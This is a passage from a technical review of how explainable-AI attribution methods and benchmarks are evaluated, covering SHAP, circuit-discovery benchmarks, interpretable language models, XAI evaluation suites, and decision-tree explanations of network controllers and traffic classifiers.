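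Butler and colleagues note that SHAP can score below 0 on this metric, but the alarm model shows that the metric can penalize even correct Shapley values. Adding the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.4 to an output of 0 with no features gives an *R*² of 0.64. A linear formula with the same two scores but a starting value of −0.15 gives 0.82. Only an explanation that includes the interaction reaches 1. The metric therefore favors methods fitted to predict outputs, such as SPEX, ProxySPEX and the linear fits, over SHAP, which is not fitted that way.

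The comparison with linear fits is fairer, and Butler and colleagues plot it as quality against compute. They used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* evaluations, or about 6,900 to 27,700 for a 400-word review. The linear fit soon stopped improving because it cannot represent interactions. ProxySPEX did better even with few evaluations, and its lead grew with more. SPEX caught up with the linear fit only at the larger budgets, so a test at one small budget would have ranked it below the simpler method.

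The ProxySPEX timings also show why counting evaluations is not enough. ProxySPEX needed a tenth as many evaluations as SPEX to reach the same quality, but it was only about three times as fast on a small text model and five times as fast on a larger image-and-text model. Fitting the trees also takes time, which matters less when the model being explained is slower.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. Random hiding removes half the words on average, so a high *R*² mostly describes the model's behaviour on text with many words missing. ProxySPEX can also miss an interaction when no smaller subset of its features has an effect, as in the XOR task of XAI-TRIS, where neither shape alone predicts the class. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do badly on such functions.

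### Explaining the parts inside a language model

The same questions arise when researchers score a model's internal components instead of its input words. A large model has many more components than a prompt has words. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that do this. In one part, a method has to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and completing a sentence with the correct one of two names.

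To test a circuit, a program runs the model on a prompt but gives everything outside the circuit the values it would have on an altered prompt with a different answer. If *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, the faithfulness of circuit *C* is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *N* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. The benchmark calculates this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model and draws a curve. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

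Scoring a connection exactly requires replacing it alone and rerunning the model, which takes one run per connection. Mueller and colleagues could do this only for their two smallest language models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect in a few runs, however many connections there are.

The exact method did not always score best, even where it was practical to run. On the name task, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 Small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where a version of attribution patching based on Integrated Gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method may have done worse because it took so long to run that they had to use fewer examples than for the approximation. The next table shows the CMD of the Integrated Gradients version on models of different sizes.

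| Model | Parameters | Names | Multiple choice | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.02 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On the name task, the circuits were as faithful for the largest model as for the smallest. They were less faithful on the harder tasks, but those results exclude the smaller models, which performed too poorly to be included. These missing results make it hard to separate the effect of model size from that of task difficulty, and the models also come from four different families.

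*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the benchmark. The best results came from averaging several methods and from discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. But the team that averaged methods submitted results only for the two smallest models. The team that discarded unstable connections did well on most tasks, but its CMD for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the Integrated Gradients version.

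The highest CPR for GPT-2 on the name task rose to 2.43. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit made only of components that favour the right answer can favour it more strongly than the whole model does. An average of 2.43 may help someone looking for such components, but a circuit that behaves so differently from the model does not describe it faithfully. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) criticizes CPR for rewarding this overshoot. It also objects that both scores give circuits containing 50% of the model as much weight as circuits containing 1%, although almost any method succeeds at 50%.

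Their main concern is components that replace one another, an internal version of the "*a* or *b*" model. In GPT-2, some components copy the right name into the answer, and backups take over if those components fail. When the researchers replaced each group separately, the main group had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups looked more important. When they also held other components fixed to stop them from compensating, the main group had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

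Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, replaces whole sets of components at once and gradually learns which sets have the largest effect. On the benchmark's public test data, a single run beat the published circuits of a recent competitor on CMD. The researchers write that the compute it needs does not grow with the number of components, but this is because the user fixes the number of training steps in advance. A larger model might need more steps to reach the same quality, and only a plot of quality against steps could show whether it does.

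Explanations at the level of single neurons may need separate tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the benchmark to test another gradient method on Llama-3.1, but notes that the benchmark's circuits consist of much larger units.

### SHAP scores for 116 internal features

One way to get smaller units is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable idea. Mueller and colleagues found that these features were no better than the model's ordinary neurons in the benchmark's tests of locating specific concepts.

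Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, asked whether SHAP can show which of these features matter. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using 32,768 features from the middle of GPT-2 Small, then calculated SHAP scores for the classifiers' outputs. For 116 features that were active often enough and that the classifier used, they also raised each feature's activity inside GPT-2 and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

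The sizes of the SHAP scores had weak but statistically significant correlations with the sizes of these effects, 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. Whether SHAP marked a feature as positive or negative had no significant relationship to whether the feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". Yet on the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, so their agreement was poor evidence that their scores matched the measured effects.

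However, the experiment tested both SHAP and whether GPT-2 uses the features in the same way as the classifier, because the SHAP scores explained the classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2. The SHAP calculation was exact for the linear classifier, so sampling error cannot explain the mismatch.

The result for direction also has a simpler explanation in the linear case. As in the earlier risk-score example, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its difference from the baseline, which here is its average activity in 100 background sentences. The researchers averaged these scores over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset. The positive and negative differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the average depends largely on which 100 sentences formed the background. The classifier's raw weights do not have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was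 0.41. SHAP scores for individual sentences also did better on direction than the averages, but their correlations were only about 0.1.

A second experiment tested SHAP against a known answer. The researchers added an opinionated clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one opinionated word from a sentence, and checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activity had changed. SHAP scored a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after additions, but only 52% of the time, about chance, after deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If so, features may have been involved even when an auditor finds no important one after a deletion.

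GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so these numbers cannot show whether SHAP gets better or worse as models grow.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because nothing in the training makes them reliable. At the company Guide Labs, they trained a language model, Steerling-8B, so that certain explanations would be faithful by design. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

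- **Agreement.** The scores predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input, to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity.** The training prepared the model for changes of that kind.

In the alarm model, the packet rate has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing that feature alone makes the output drop by 0.8. If the tolerance is 0.1, the value fails the agreement condition for that change. A grey square on a photograph fails the validity condition if the network never saw one in training. The definition is useful because it requires researchers to specify the change, which most faithfulness metrics leave implicit.

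Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, splits its internal state into three parts just before it produces its output: known concepts, for which the researchers supplied about 33,000 labels; unknown concepts, which it learned without labels; and a remainder. The score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts, so changing a concept's contribution at this step changes the score by the same amount. Calculating the contributions takes almost no extra computation, but they do not show why the earlier layers activated a concept.

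The model learned by filling in hidden words, so a hidden word is a familiar input and a sensible baseline for input words. Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, and describe the points on the line from the hidden word to the actual word as states the model was trained on. But the training included only hidden words and actual words, not mixtures of the two, so only the ends of the line are sure to be valid inputs. Occlusion would avoid this problem.

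To study scaling, the team trained smaller models with amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold, using both this design and an ordinary one that predicts the next word. All four measures they tracked improved as computation increased. Larger models were better at detecting the known concepts and at keeping known and unknown concepts separate. More training text mainly improved the match between a concept's label and the words the concept promotes. Another language model rated this match from 1 to 5.

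The researchers then used the small models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, once from total computation and once from model size and amount of text separately. Both predictions were accurate for detection of known concepts but less accurate for the other three measures.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of known and unknown concepts (low is good) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
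| Share of the output that comes from concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between labels and words (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

According to the paper, the overlap was lower than the first prediction but more than twice the second, so the trend for that measure is uncertain.

The improvement with size is encouraging, since many people had expected interpretability to get harder as models grew. But none of the four measures tests agreement by changing an input and comparing the result with the attribution, and training directly rewarded the model for three of them. The measured 88% of the output that comes from concepts also includes unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one and have no human-readable labels. The share that a person could read is therefore at most 88% and could be much lower.

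The design seems to reduce a model's ability only slightly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer makes up about 4% of its parameters, and that share would shrink in larger models. The main obstacle is that developers have to plan the explanations before training. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees if a developer adds the design to a finished model. Someone who has to explain another company's model cannot use the design.

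## What do existing evaluation suites cover, and what do they miss?

Evaluation suites are meant to help people choose among post hoc methods for explaining a trained model. The user supplies an explanation method, and most suites provide everything else needed to score it and compare it with others.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) built a suite of this kind for tabular data in *OpenXAI*. To test a new method on loan applications, a researcher would go through five steps:

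1. Load a dataset, such as German Credit, which has 1,000 cases.
2. Load a model that Agarwal's group has already trained on it, either a logistic regression or a neural network.
3. Run the new method on the model and the test cases to get a score for each feature.
4. Apply a metric to each explanation.
5. Average the results over up to 1,000 test cases and compare it with the averages for six established methods and for random scores.

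As in EXACT, every method explains the same model, and the random scores show what a method would get without using any information about that model.

XAIB, the suite presented in *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2025), also stores the dataset and model behind every score and numbers each release of its software. Without version numbers, two researchers could report different scores for the same method because someone changed the metric's code between their tests. The fault in Captum's DeepLIFT showed how much such implementation details can matter.

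### Six suites compared

The other general-purpose suites differ mainly in what they supply. *Quantus* provides metrics for neural networks, and users bring their own data. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) provides 53 tabular datasets but only nine metrics. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues) uses 22 small tests, each with an expected result. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covers text classifiers.

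| Suite | Data | Reference answers | Correctness | Consistency | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | Tabular | Weights of a logistic regression or of a synthetic labelling rule | 8 faithfulness metrics | 3 metrics for small input changes | No metric |
| Quantus | Images, time series, tabular | None supplied | 12 faithfulness metrics | 12 robustness metrics | No category |
| BEExAI | Tabular | None | 6 faithfulness metrics | 1 metric for small input changes | No metric |
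| Compare-xAI | Mostly small synthetic tables, some images and text | Expected patterns | Fidelity tests | Stability and manipulation tests, run once | Stress tests and run time |
| XAIB | Small classification datasets | Set by each metric | A category for it | Categories for repeated runs and similar inputs | No category |
| EvalxNLP | Text | Words marked by people | 4 faithfulness metrics | None yet | No metric |

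The counts for Quantus come from Sithakoul and colleagues, and the list of data types Quantus supports comes from Ecosyste.ms. More specialized comparisons, such as LATEC (images and 3D data) and *DocXEval* (documents), include kinds of data that most of these suites lack.

Only Compare-xAI measures scalability. It records how long each method takes and includes tests with many words. But it runs every method with its default settings, so it reports a single combination of quality and time for each one rather than the curve of quality against time that an operator needs.

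Most suites also cover a narrow range of explanations. The XAIB paper reviewed five earlier projects and found that all five handled only feature importance, mostly for classification. XAIB adds methods that explain an output by showing similar examples, and BEExAI adds regression.

BEExAI's breadth depends on a single baseline, which replaces removed features with zero. Sithakoul and colleagues justify this by noting that a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, so an input of zeros tends to give an output near zero. But they also benchmark XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. Trees compare each feature with a threshold instead of multiplying it by a weight, so there is no reason to expect an input of zeros to give an output near zero.

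A suite has to be maintained as methods and software change. By May 2026, version 0.5.3 of Quantus was more than two years old, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, but Good First Issue's *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* recorded a change to its code in July 2025. Researchers who install that version may therefore be running different software from those who download the latest code. XAIB's developers found clear version numbers in OpenXAI but none in Compare-xAI's code. Without version numbers, it is harder to find out why a score has changed.

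### What OpenXAI counts as the right answer

OpenXAI takes its ground truth for real data from logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can read the weights, so they look like a natural reference. The next table shows two of the scores that Agarwal and colleagues report for HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features. Rank agreement compares each explanation with the weights. The other score is the average change in the predicted probability after adding a little random noise to the top-ranked features, and a larger change counts as better.

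| Method | Rank agreement | Effect of noise on top features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.076 |
| Random scores | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Gradient × input | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.029 | 0.045 |

SHAP matched the reference ranking less often than random numbers did. This result mostly follows from the choice of reference, although Agarwal and colleagues present results like it as a way to identify the limitations of explanation methods. The gradient of a logistic regression is its list of weights multiplied by a single positive number, so the plain gradient always ranks the features as the reference does. SHAP measures something different, because its scores also depend on how far each feature is from its baseline.

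In the earlier risk-score example, with the machine's usual activity as the baseline, the SHAP scores are 2 for failed logins and 4 for new connections, while the weights are 2 and 1. The two rankings are opposite, so SHAP's rank agreement would be 0 even though its scores are calculated correctly.

Integrated Gradients should have the same problem, since on a linear model with a baseline of zero it ranks features the same way as gradient × input. Yet it scored 1.000, while gradient × input scored 0.029. The most likely explanation is that OpenXAI's version doesn't multiply by the distance from the baseline and returns only the average gradient. If so, the perfect score does not apply to the method that Sundararajan and colleagues defined.

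On a linear model, the noise metric also rewards methods that rank features by weight, so it doesn't independently confirm the ranking. A metric that set features to their baseline instead would favour SHAP. A fairer test would compare each method with a reference calculated from that method's own definition, which takes almost no computation for a linear model.

Agarwal and colleagues note that an accurate model may use features that are merely correlated with the ones that determine the label, in which case a faithful explanation gets a poor score. To prevent this, they make all features in OpenXAI's synthetic data independent within well-separated clusters of cases and give each cluster its own weights, so that no feature can substitute for another. They prove that the most accurate model for such data follows the planted explanation. However, a trained model may be less accurate than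 that, and independent features leave out the suppressors and correlations that cause many of the difficulties in real data.

### Sampling noise in the stability scores

One of OpenXAI's three stability metrics, relative input stability, compares the relative change in an explanation with the relative change in the input:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{y}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\,/\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x-y\rVert\,/\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

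Here *y* is a slightly altered input with the same predicted class. Dividing by the size of the explanation removes the dependence on scale that ordinary sensitivity has.

But variation between runs can still inflate the result. Suppose a method's scores change by 1% from one run to the next. If *y* differs from *x* by only 0.01%, the metric will be around 100, even if the change in input has no effect on the scores.

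Random sampling probably worsened some methods' stability scores in OpenXAI's results. For logistic regression on German Credit, plain gradients scored −0.01 and SmoothGrad scored 8.87, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which should make it smoother, and every gradient of a logistic regression points in the same direction. Its random sampling is therefore a more plausible cause of the higher score than a stronger reaction to the input. LIME and SHAP, which also use sampling, scored 9.59 and 10.01.

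OpenXAI also checks whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, for example by comparing average metric scores for men and women. None of the other five suites has a set of metrics for this. A difference in scores can be misleading, because the same noise moves a probability near 0.5 almost three times as far as one near 0.9 in a logistic regression. Equally good explanations can therefore score differently for two groups whose typical probabilities differ. A gap is better evidence that an explanation method treats the groups differently if other methods show no such gap on the same model.

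OpenXAI publishes its results on leaderboards, and researchers can ask to have their own methods added. Public data and models let anyone check a result, but they also let developers tune a method to the test. EXACT avoids this by hiding its test images. XAIB's developers argue that it is hard to tune a method to many datasets and metrics at once. But a developer only has to do well on the metric most users look at. On OpenXAI's logistic regression models, returning the gradient as the explanation guarantees first place, alone or tied, on rank agreement.

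### Testing for patterns instead of exact scores

Belaid and colleagues avoid much of the dispute over definitions by testing whether an explanation has the right pattern. In one of their tests, a model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms play identical roles, so the explanation should give them equal scores. In another test, a cough adds another 10 to the output, so it should score higher than the fever.

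When both symptoms are present, Shapley values for the second model are 50 for the cough and 40 for the fever, while occlusion gives 90 and 80. These scores differ greatly, but both methods pass because they rank the cough first. Checking only the ranking is a weaker requirement, since scores of 1,000 for the cough and 1 for the fever would also pass.

Compare-xAI runs each test once, without fixing the random seed, to imitate a user who knows little about the explanation method and accepts its first result. This is a reasonable way to measure what such users get, but it cannot show whether a second run would give the same result. Belaid and colleagues argue that averaging over many tests keeps the overall result stable.

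That overall result, called comprehensibility, is the average of a method's scores in five categories: fidelity, resistance to manipulation, stability, simplicity and stress. Half of the methods scored between 0.70 and 0.85, so they look similar, but the gap between a method's best and worst category averaged 71.9 percentage points. A method with four perfect categories and 0.2 for resistance to manipulation would average 0.84, the same as a method with 0.84 in every category. The two would not be equally useful to an auditor who suspects that a developer is hiding something, because the first is easier to manipulate.

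Many of the explanation methods in Compare-xAI work only with certain models, so they are not all run on the same tests. On average, a method was eligible for about 12 of the 22 tests. Compare-xAI also shows category scores and individual test results, which are more useful than the average score for choosing a method.

### Attempts to put the metrics in order

The suites group their metrics differently, partly because researchers do not agree on what makes an explanation good. Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed the most influential list, of twelve properties, in a 2023 review. XAIB uses these properties as its categories.

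| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Correctness (the explanation describes the model accurately), completeness (it covers all of the model's reasoning), consistency (repeated runs agree), continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), contrastivity (it distinguishes this output from others), covariate complexity (how complicated its features are) |
| Presentation | Compactness (its size), composition (its organization), confidence (whether it includes accurate information about uncertainty) |
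| User | Context (its usefulness for the user's purpose), coherence (its agreement with what the user knows), controllability (how far the user can interact with it) |

The list of twelve properties separates questions that a single quality score would combine, such as whether an explanation is true and whether it is short. But none of the properties measures how much computation an explanation takes, so a suite built on the list can cover all twelve and still ignore scalability.

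Dembinsky and colleagues reduced the list to seven properties to organize the 41 groups of metrics in their review. Two concern interpretation, namely parsimony (the explanation is brief) and plausibility. The other five are technical and include continuity and consistency, both kept from the longer list. Coverage is whether the method can explain every input or output, and efficiency includes both the time a method takes and how well it scales to larger models and inputs. They merged correctness and completeness into fidelity, because an explanation that leaves out an important feature misrepresents the model just as one that includes an irrelevant feature does.

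These lists also help readers notice when two papers use the same word for different things. In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) searched 11,884 records, examined the 65 studies that met their criteria, and found that "completeness" can mean either the number of cases an explanation covers or how much of the model's behaviour it describes. A method that explains all 100 of a monitor's alarms but always leaves out one of the two features involved is complete only in the first sense.

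But a list of properties is not enough to decide which metric to trust or which settings to use. Velmurugan and colleagues note that results on tabular data often change when researchers adjust the evaluation settings.

### What should a study report?

OpenXAI's paper seems to omit a setting that readers would need to reproduce its results. Agarwal and colleagues write that they calculated the overlap between top features for lists of every possible length and combined the results. On HELOC, which has 23 features, two random rankings would then share 52% of their top features on average, but the paper's table gives 14.9% for random scores. That is close to the 15.2% expected for lists of one to six features, so they seem to have used only about the top quarter of the features.

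In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed a remedy in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*. Every study that introduces a metric would include a form with 12 fields. Researchers would use it to state which property the metric measures, what assumptions it relies on, whether code is available, how they validated the metric, when it fails, and what to conclude if its results conflict with those of other metrics. They could leave a field empty if they explained why.

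The most unusual field is "gaming risk", a way to get a good score without providing a better explanation. The entry could be "return the same explanation for every input" for many stability metrics, and "return the gradient" for OpenXAI's rank agreement on logistic regression. Such an entry takes little time to write and would warn users before they build a leaderboard on the metric.

Gipiškis and Kurasova fill in a card for deletion as an example. They warn that a method could score well by choosing features whose removal produces an out-of-distribution input. They also list correlated features as a known cause of failure, because the model can use a feature that is still present.

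However, their card describes success as a "high" deletion score, although lower scores are better. Correlated features can raise the score. If a model needs only *a*, removing *a* and then *b* gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0, with an area of 0.25. If either feature is enough, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0, and the area rises to 0.75. The card instead says that correlated features make the score artificially low. The template would be safer with added fields for the formula and for whether higher or lower scores are better. XAIB already stores the direction with every metric.

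The reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 is for studies that use an attribution method, whether or not they introduce a metric. Its ten items cover three subjects:

- **The question.** Which model and output does the attribution explain, what counts as a feature, and what is the baseline?
- **The method.** How does it treat absent features, which path or sampling plan does it follow, which mathematical conditions does it meet, and how large is its approximation error?
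- **The evidence.** What happened when the researchers scrambled the model's weights or the training labels, how did the method score for faithfulness and stability, and which known failures could apply?

Sarpong and Commey also suggest an order for investigating a disagreement between two methods. A researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then measures each method's approximation error. The researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. The contrast between SHAP and plain gradients in OpenXAI would fail the second check.

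One of their two worked examples is a short report on exact Shapley values for a credit model with 14 features and 1,000 background cases. It includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and it reports an infidelity of 0.012 as a measure of faithfulness. The checklist also includes a stability metric, but this example doesn't report one.

The infidelity is also hard to interpret without a comparison. An explanation that scored every feature zero would predict no change in output, so its infidelity would be the average squared change. If the noise typically moved the predicted probability by 0.11, this useless explanation would also get about 0.012. Both proposals would be stronger if they required reporting a trivial explanation's score next to every result, as OpenXAI does with random scores.

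Neither proposal is a formal standard or sets a score that an explanation must reach. Gipiškis and Kurasova knew of no earlier documentation standard for XAI metrics. They suggest that conferences add the card to their existing reproducibility checklists, starting with specialized workshops.

### Do people benefit from explanations with high scores?

The suites provide little evidence that methods with good scores help people understand a model. For example, Compare-xAI's comprehensibility score comes entirely from automatic tests. Belaid and colleagues reason that each failed test means extra work for a user who wants a correct interpretation, but they did not measure that work.

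Dhaini and colleagues asked 20 participants to try EvalxNLP and rate it from 1 to 5. The average rating was above 3 on every question. The questions were about the software, such as how easy it was to use, so the ratings do not show whether any explanation helped someone predict or correct a classifier's output.

According to Dembinsky and colleagues, a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues found that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. Agarwal and colleagues cite three other studies. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists often trusted explanations too much and misused them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied whether misleading explanations could persuade experts to deploy a racially biased model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people were worse at noticing and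 correcting a model's mistakes when the model was supposed to be interpretable, possibly because they had too much information to process.

These findings suggest that an explanation can increase trust without improving decisions. They do not show whether methods with higher faithfulness scores help people more. The study of brain scans described earlier came closer to answering this, because it checked automatic metrics against radiologists' judgements. But radiologists may approve of an explanation that does not improve their diagnoses.

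EvalxNLP's results on film reviews show why one automatic score cannot replace another. DeepLIFT scored best overall on faithfulness, Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP's explanations best matched the words that people had marked. A developer looking for errors in the classifier would have reason to choose DeepLIFT, while readers would probably find SHAP's explanations the most convincing.

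A poor result in a user study does not show that an explanation is unfaithful, because a faithful explanation can be badly presented. For example, users may get nothing from a table of 80 correct attributions but find a chart of the top three very helpful. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore recommend testing faithfulness separately from whether people can understand the explanation.

An experiment could vary both the correctness of the attributions and their format. Researchers would show some participants the correct attributions and others the same numbers assigned to the wrong features. Half of each group would see a short chart and half a long table, and everyone would predict how the model's output changes when a feature is removed. Suppose participants with the correct attributions are right 80% of the time with the chart and 55% with the table, while those with the wrong attributions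 are right 35% and 50% of the time. The chart would then make predictions less accurate when the attributions are wrong, and a study that tested only correct attributions would find just the chart's benefit.

EvalxNLP would suit such an experiment because, after the user study, Dhaini and colleagues added a language model that describes the attributions in ordinary sentences. They instruct it to put the existing scores into words and not to give its own account of the classifier's decision. Comparing users who see the sentences with users who see only the scores would test the presentation, provided someone also checks that the sentences match the scores.

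## How are explanations of network controllers and traffic classifiers tested?

Researchers have applied machine learning to many tasks in computer networks. Some models are controllers, which change what the network does. They choose the bitrate of the next few seconds of a video, set how fast a computer sends data (congestion control), pick routes, or divide radio capacity among phones. Other models are classifiers, which label traffic, for instance by the application that produced it.

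Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* that network operators and machine learning researchers need different kinds of explanation. Researchers often want to know which neurons respond to which features, while operators want simple rules that link inputs to outputs, so that they can debug a controller or overrule it. For example, an operator who has to move traffic off a link needs to know why the controller chose that route and where else the traffic could go.

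Controllers are also harder to test than classifiers because each decision affects later inputs. If a video controller picks too high a bitrate, the buffer (video downloaded but not yet shown) shrinks, which leaves less room for error in the next decision. A small error in explaining one decision can therefore grow into a large one over the next minute of video.

### The 2022 call for benchmarks

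Zhang and colleagues called for benchmarks in a passage about attacks, where they warned that manipulating a model's input can make methods such as LIME give unreliable or irrelevant explanations. They wrote that the field needed benchmarks of "consistency, correctness, and scalability" to guarantee unbiased explanations, but they did not define these terms or propose any metrics. A benchmark that served their purpose would have to include deliberately manipulated traffic, since a method can do well on all three properties in ordinary traffic and still give unreliable explanations under attack.

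Their evidence of inconsistency comes from a 2020 study by Terra and colleagues, who explained a model that predicts when a 5G network will exceed its latency limit. LIME gave inconsistent explanations when several features had similar effects on a prediction, and Terra's group recommended SHAP instead.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the unusual patterns in network data, but sampling noise can reverse near-ties between features in any data. Near-ties may be more common in network data because many measurements rise and fall together. If the software reports only the top feature as the root cause, an engineer could end up checking different parts of the network after two runs.

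### Metis: trees that imitate a controller

Metis, a system by Meng and colleagues, turns a neural controller into a decision tree. It first records the controller's decisions and trains a tree to copy them. Whenever the tree's choices lead to a situation the controller would not have reached, the controller takes over, and Metis adds the controller's decisions to the training data.

Metis then picks training examples according to how much is at stake. The chance of picking a situation *s* is proportional to

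$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the total future reward if the controller stays in charge, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first. Suppose that with a nearly empty buffer, the expected reward is 10 under the controller and 2 after the worst action, while with a full buffer it is 12 and 11. The differences are 8 and 1, so the tree sees the dangerous situation eight times as often. Finally, Metis prunes the tree to a size chosen by the operator.

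The tree for Pensieve, a video controller, had 200 leaves and made the same decision as Pensieve 84.3% of the time. For the part of a traffic scheduler called AuTO that handles long data transfers, agreement was 93.6%. Replacing the controllers with the trees reduced performance by less than 2%.

The small loss makes the trees good replacements, but it is weaker evidence that they are good explanations. Pensieve's tree chose a different bitrate from Pensieve in about one case in six, and viewers hardly noticed because many of those choices mattered little. An operator who asks why Pensieve chose a particular bitrate needs the tree to match that choice, even if a different one would hardly affect the viewer.

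Meng's group also found that the trees imitated the controllers better than LIME did. To make the comparison possible, they divided the data into up to 50 clusters and fitted one LIME-style linear formula to each. But LIME is meant to describe how a model behaves near a single input, so this result is weak evidence of how well it does that.

For systems that plan a whole network at once, Metis looks for the choices that matter most. In a routing system, it gives every pairing of a route with one of its links a weight between 0 and 1, and searches for the weights *W* that minimize

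$$D(Y_W, Y_I) + \lambda_1 \lVert W\rVert + \lambda_2 H(W)$$

The first term measures how much the routing decisions change when the weights are applied. The second is the sum of the weights, which keeps the list of important pairings short, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The operator sets *λ*₁ and *λ*₂. In one example, the first hop of a route had the highest weight, and the system had chosen the shortest of three paths there.

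As a check, Meng and colleagues added up the weights on each link and found that the sums had a correlation of 0.81 with the links' traffic, which they took as a sign that the explanations were reasonable. However, a useless explanation that gave every pairing the same weight could also pass this check, because the sum for a link would then be proportional to the number of routes that use it, and links with more routes usually carry more traffic.

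### Trustee and the shortcuts in flawed datasets

In 2022, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, which also extracts decision trees but aims for the highest possible fidelity. It works in these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the data, typically 30%, and train a tree to copy the model on part of it.
2. Find the remaining cases in which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data with the model's answers.
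3. Repeat about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
4. Prune it to the few branches that cover the most cases.
5. Repeat the whole procedure about ten times and return the tree whose decisions agree most with those of the other trees.

For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with an F1 score that treats the model's outputs as the correct answers. Trustee scored 0.99 or 1.00 in all seven case studies. Its trees also showed that several models had learned quirks of their datasets.

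The clearest case was a neural network that separated virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic, with a published accuracy close to 100%. Trustee reproduced all its decisions on the test data with a tree of three yes-or-no questions, each about one byte near the start of the recording. The non-VPN recordings all began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two classes. Byte 49, for example, was usually a protocol number in VPN traffic but part of a hardware address in non-VPN traffic. The network could use this difference in format to tell the classes apart without learning anything about VPNs.

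Another model, an attack detector that used 4,480 features, relied on a counter in each packet that every router reduces by one. The dataset's creators had launched the attacks from outside their network and generated the harmless traffic inside it, so the model could use the counter to tell them apart. Jacobs and colleagues removed the counter and other prominent features and retrained the model, which still reached an F1 score of 0.990 using only some optional settings in the packets. On real traffic from a university campus, the original model's average F1 score was 0.282.

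Trustee's trees led the researchers to these faults, which is good evidence that the method is useful. But a person had to recognize each rule as absurd and then find its cause in the raw data. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that finding no fault does not show that a model can be trusted.

### What high fidelity does not prove

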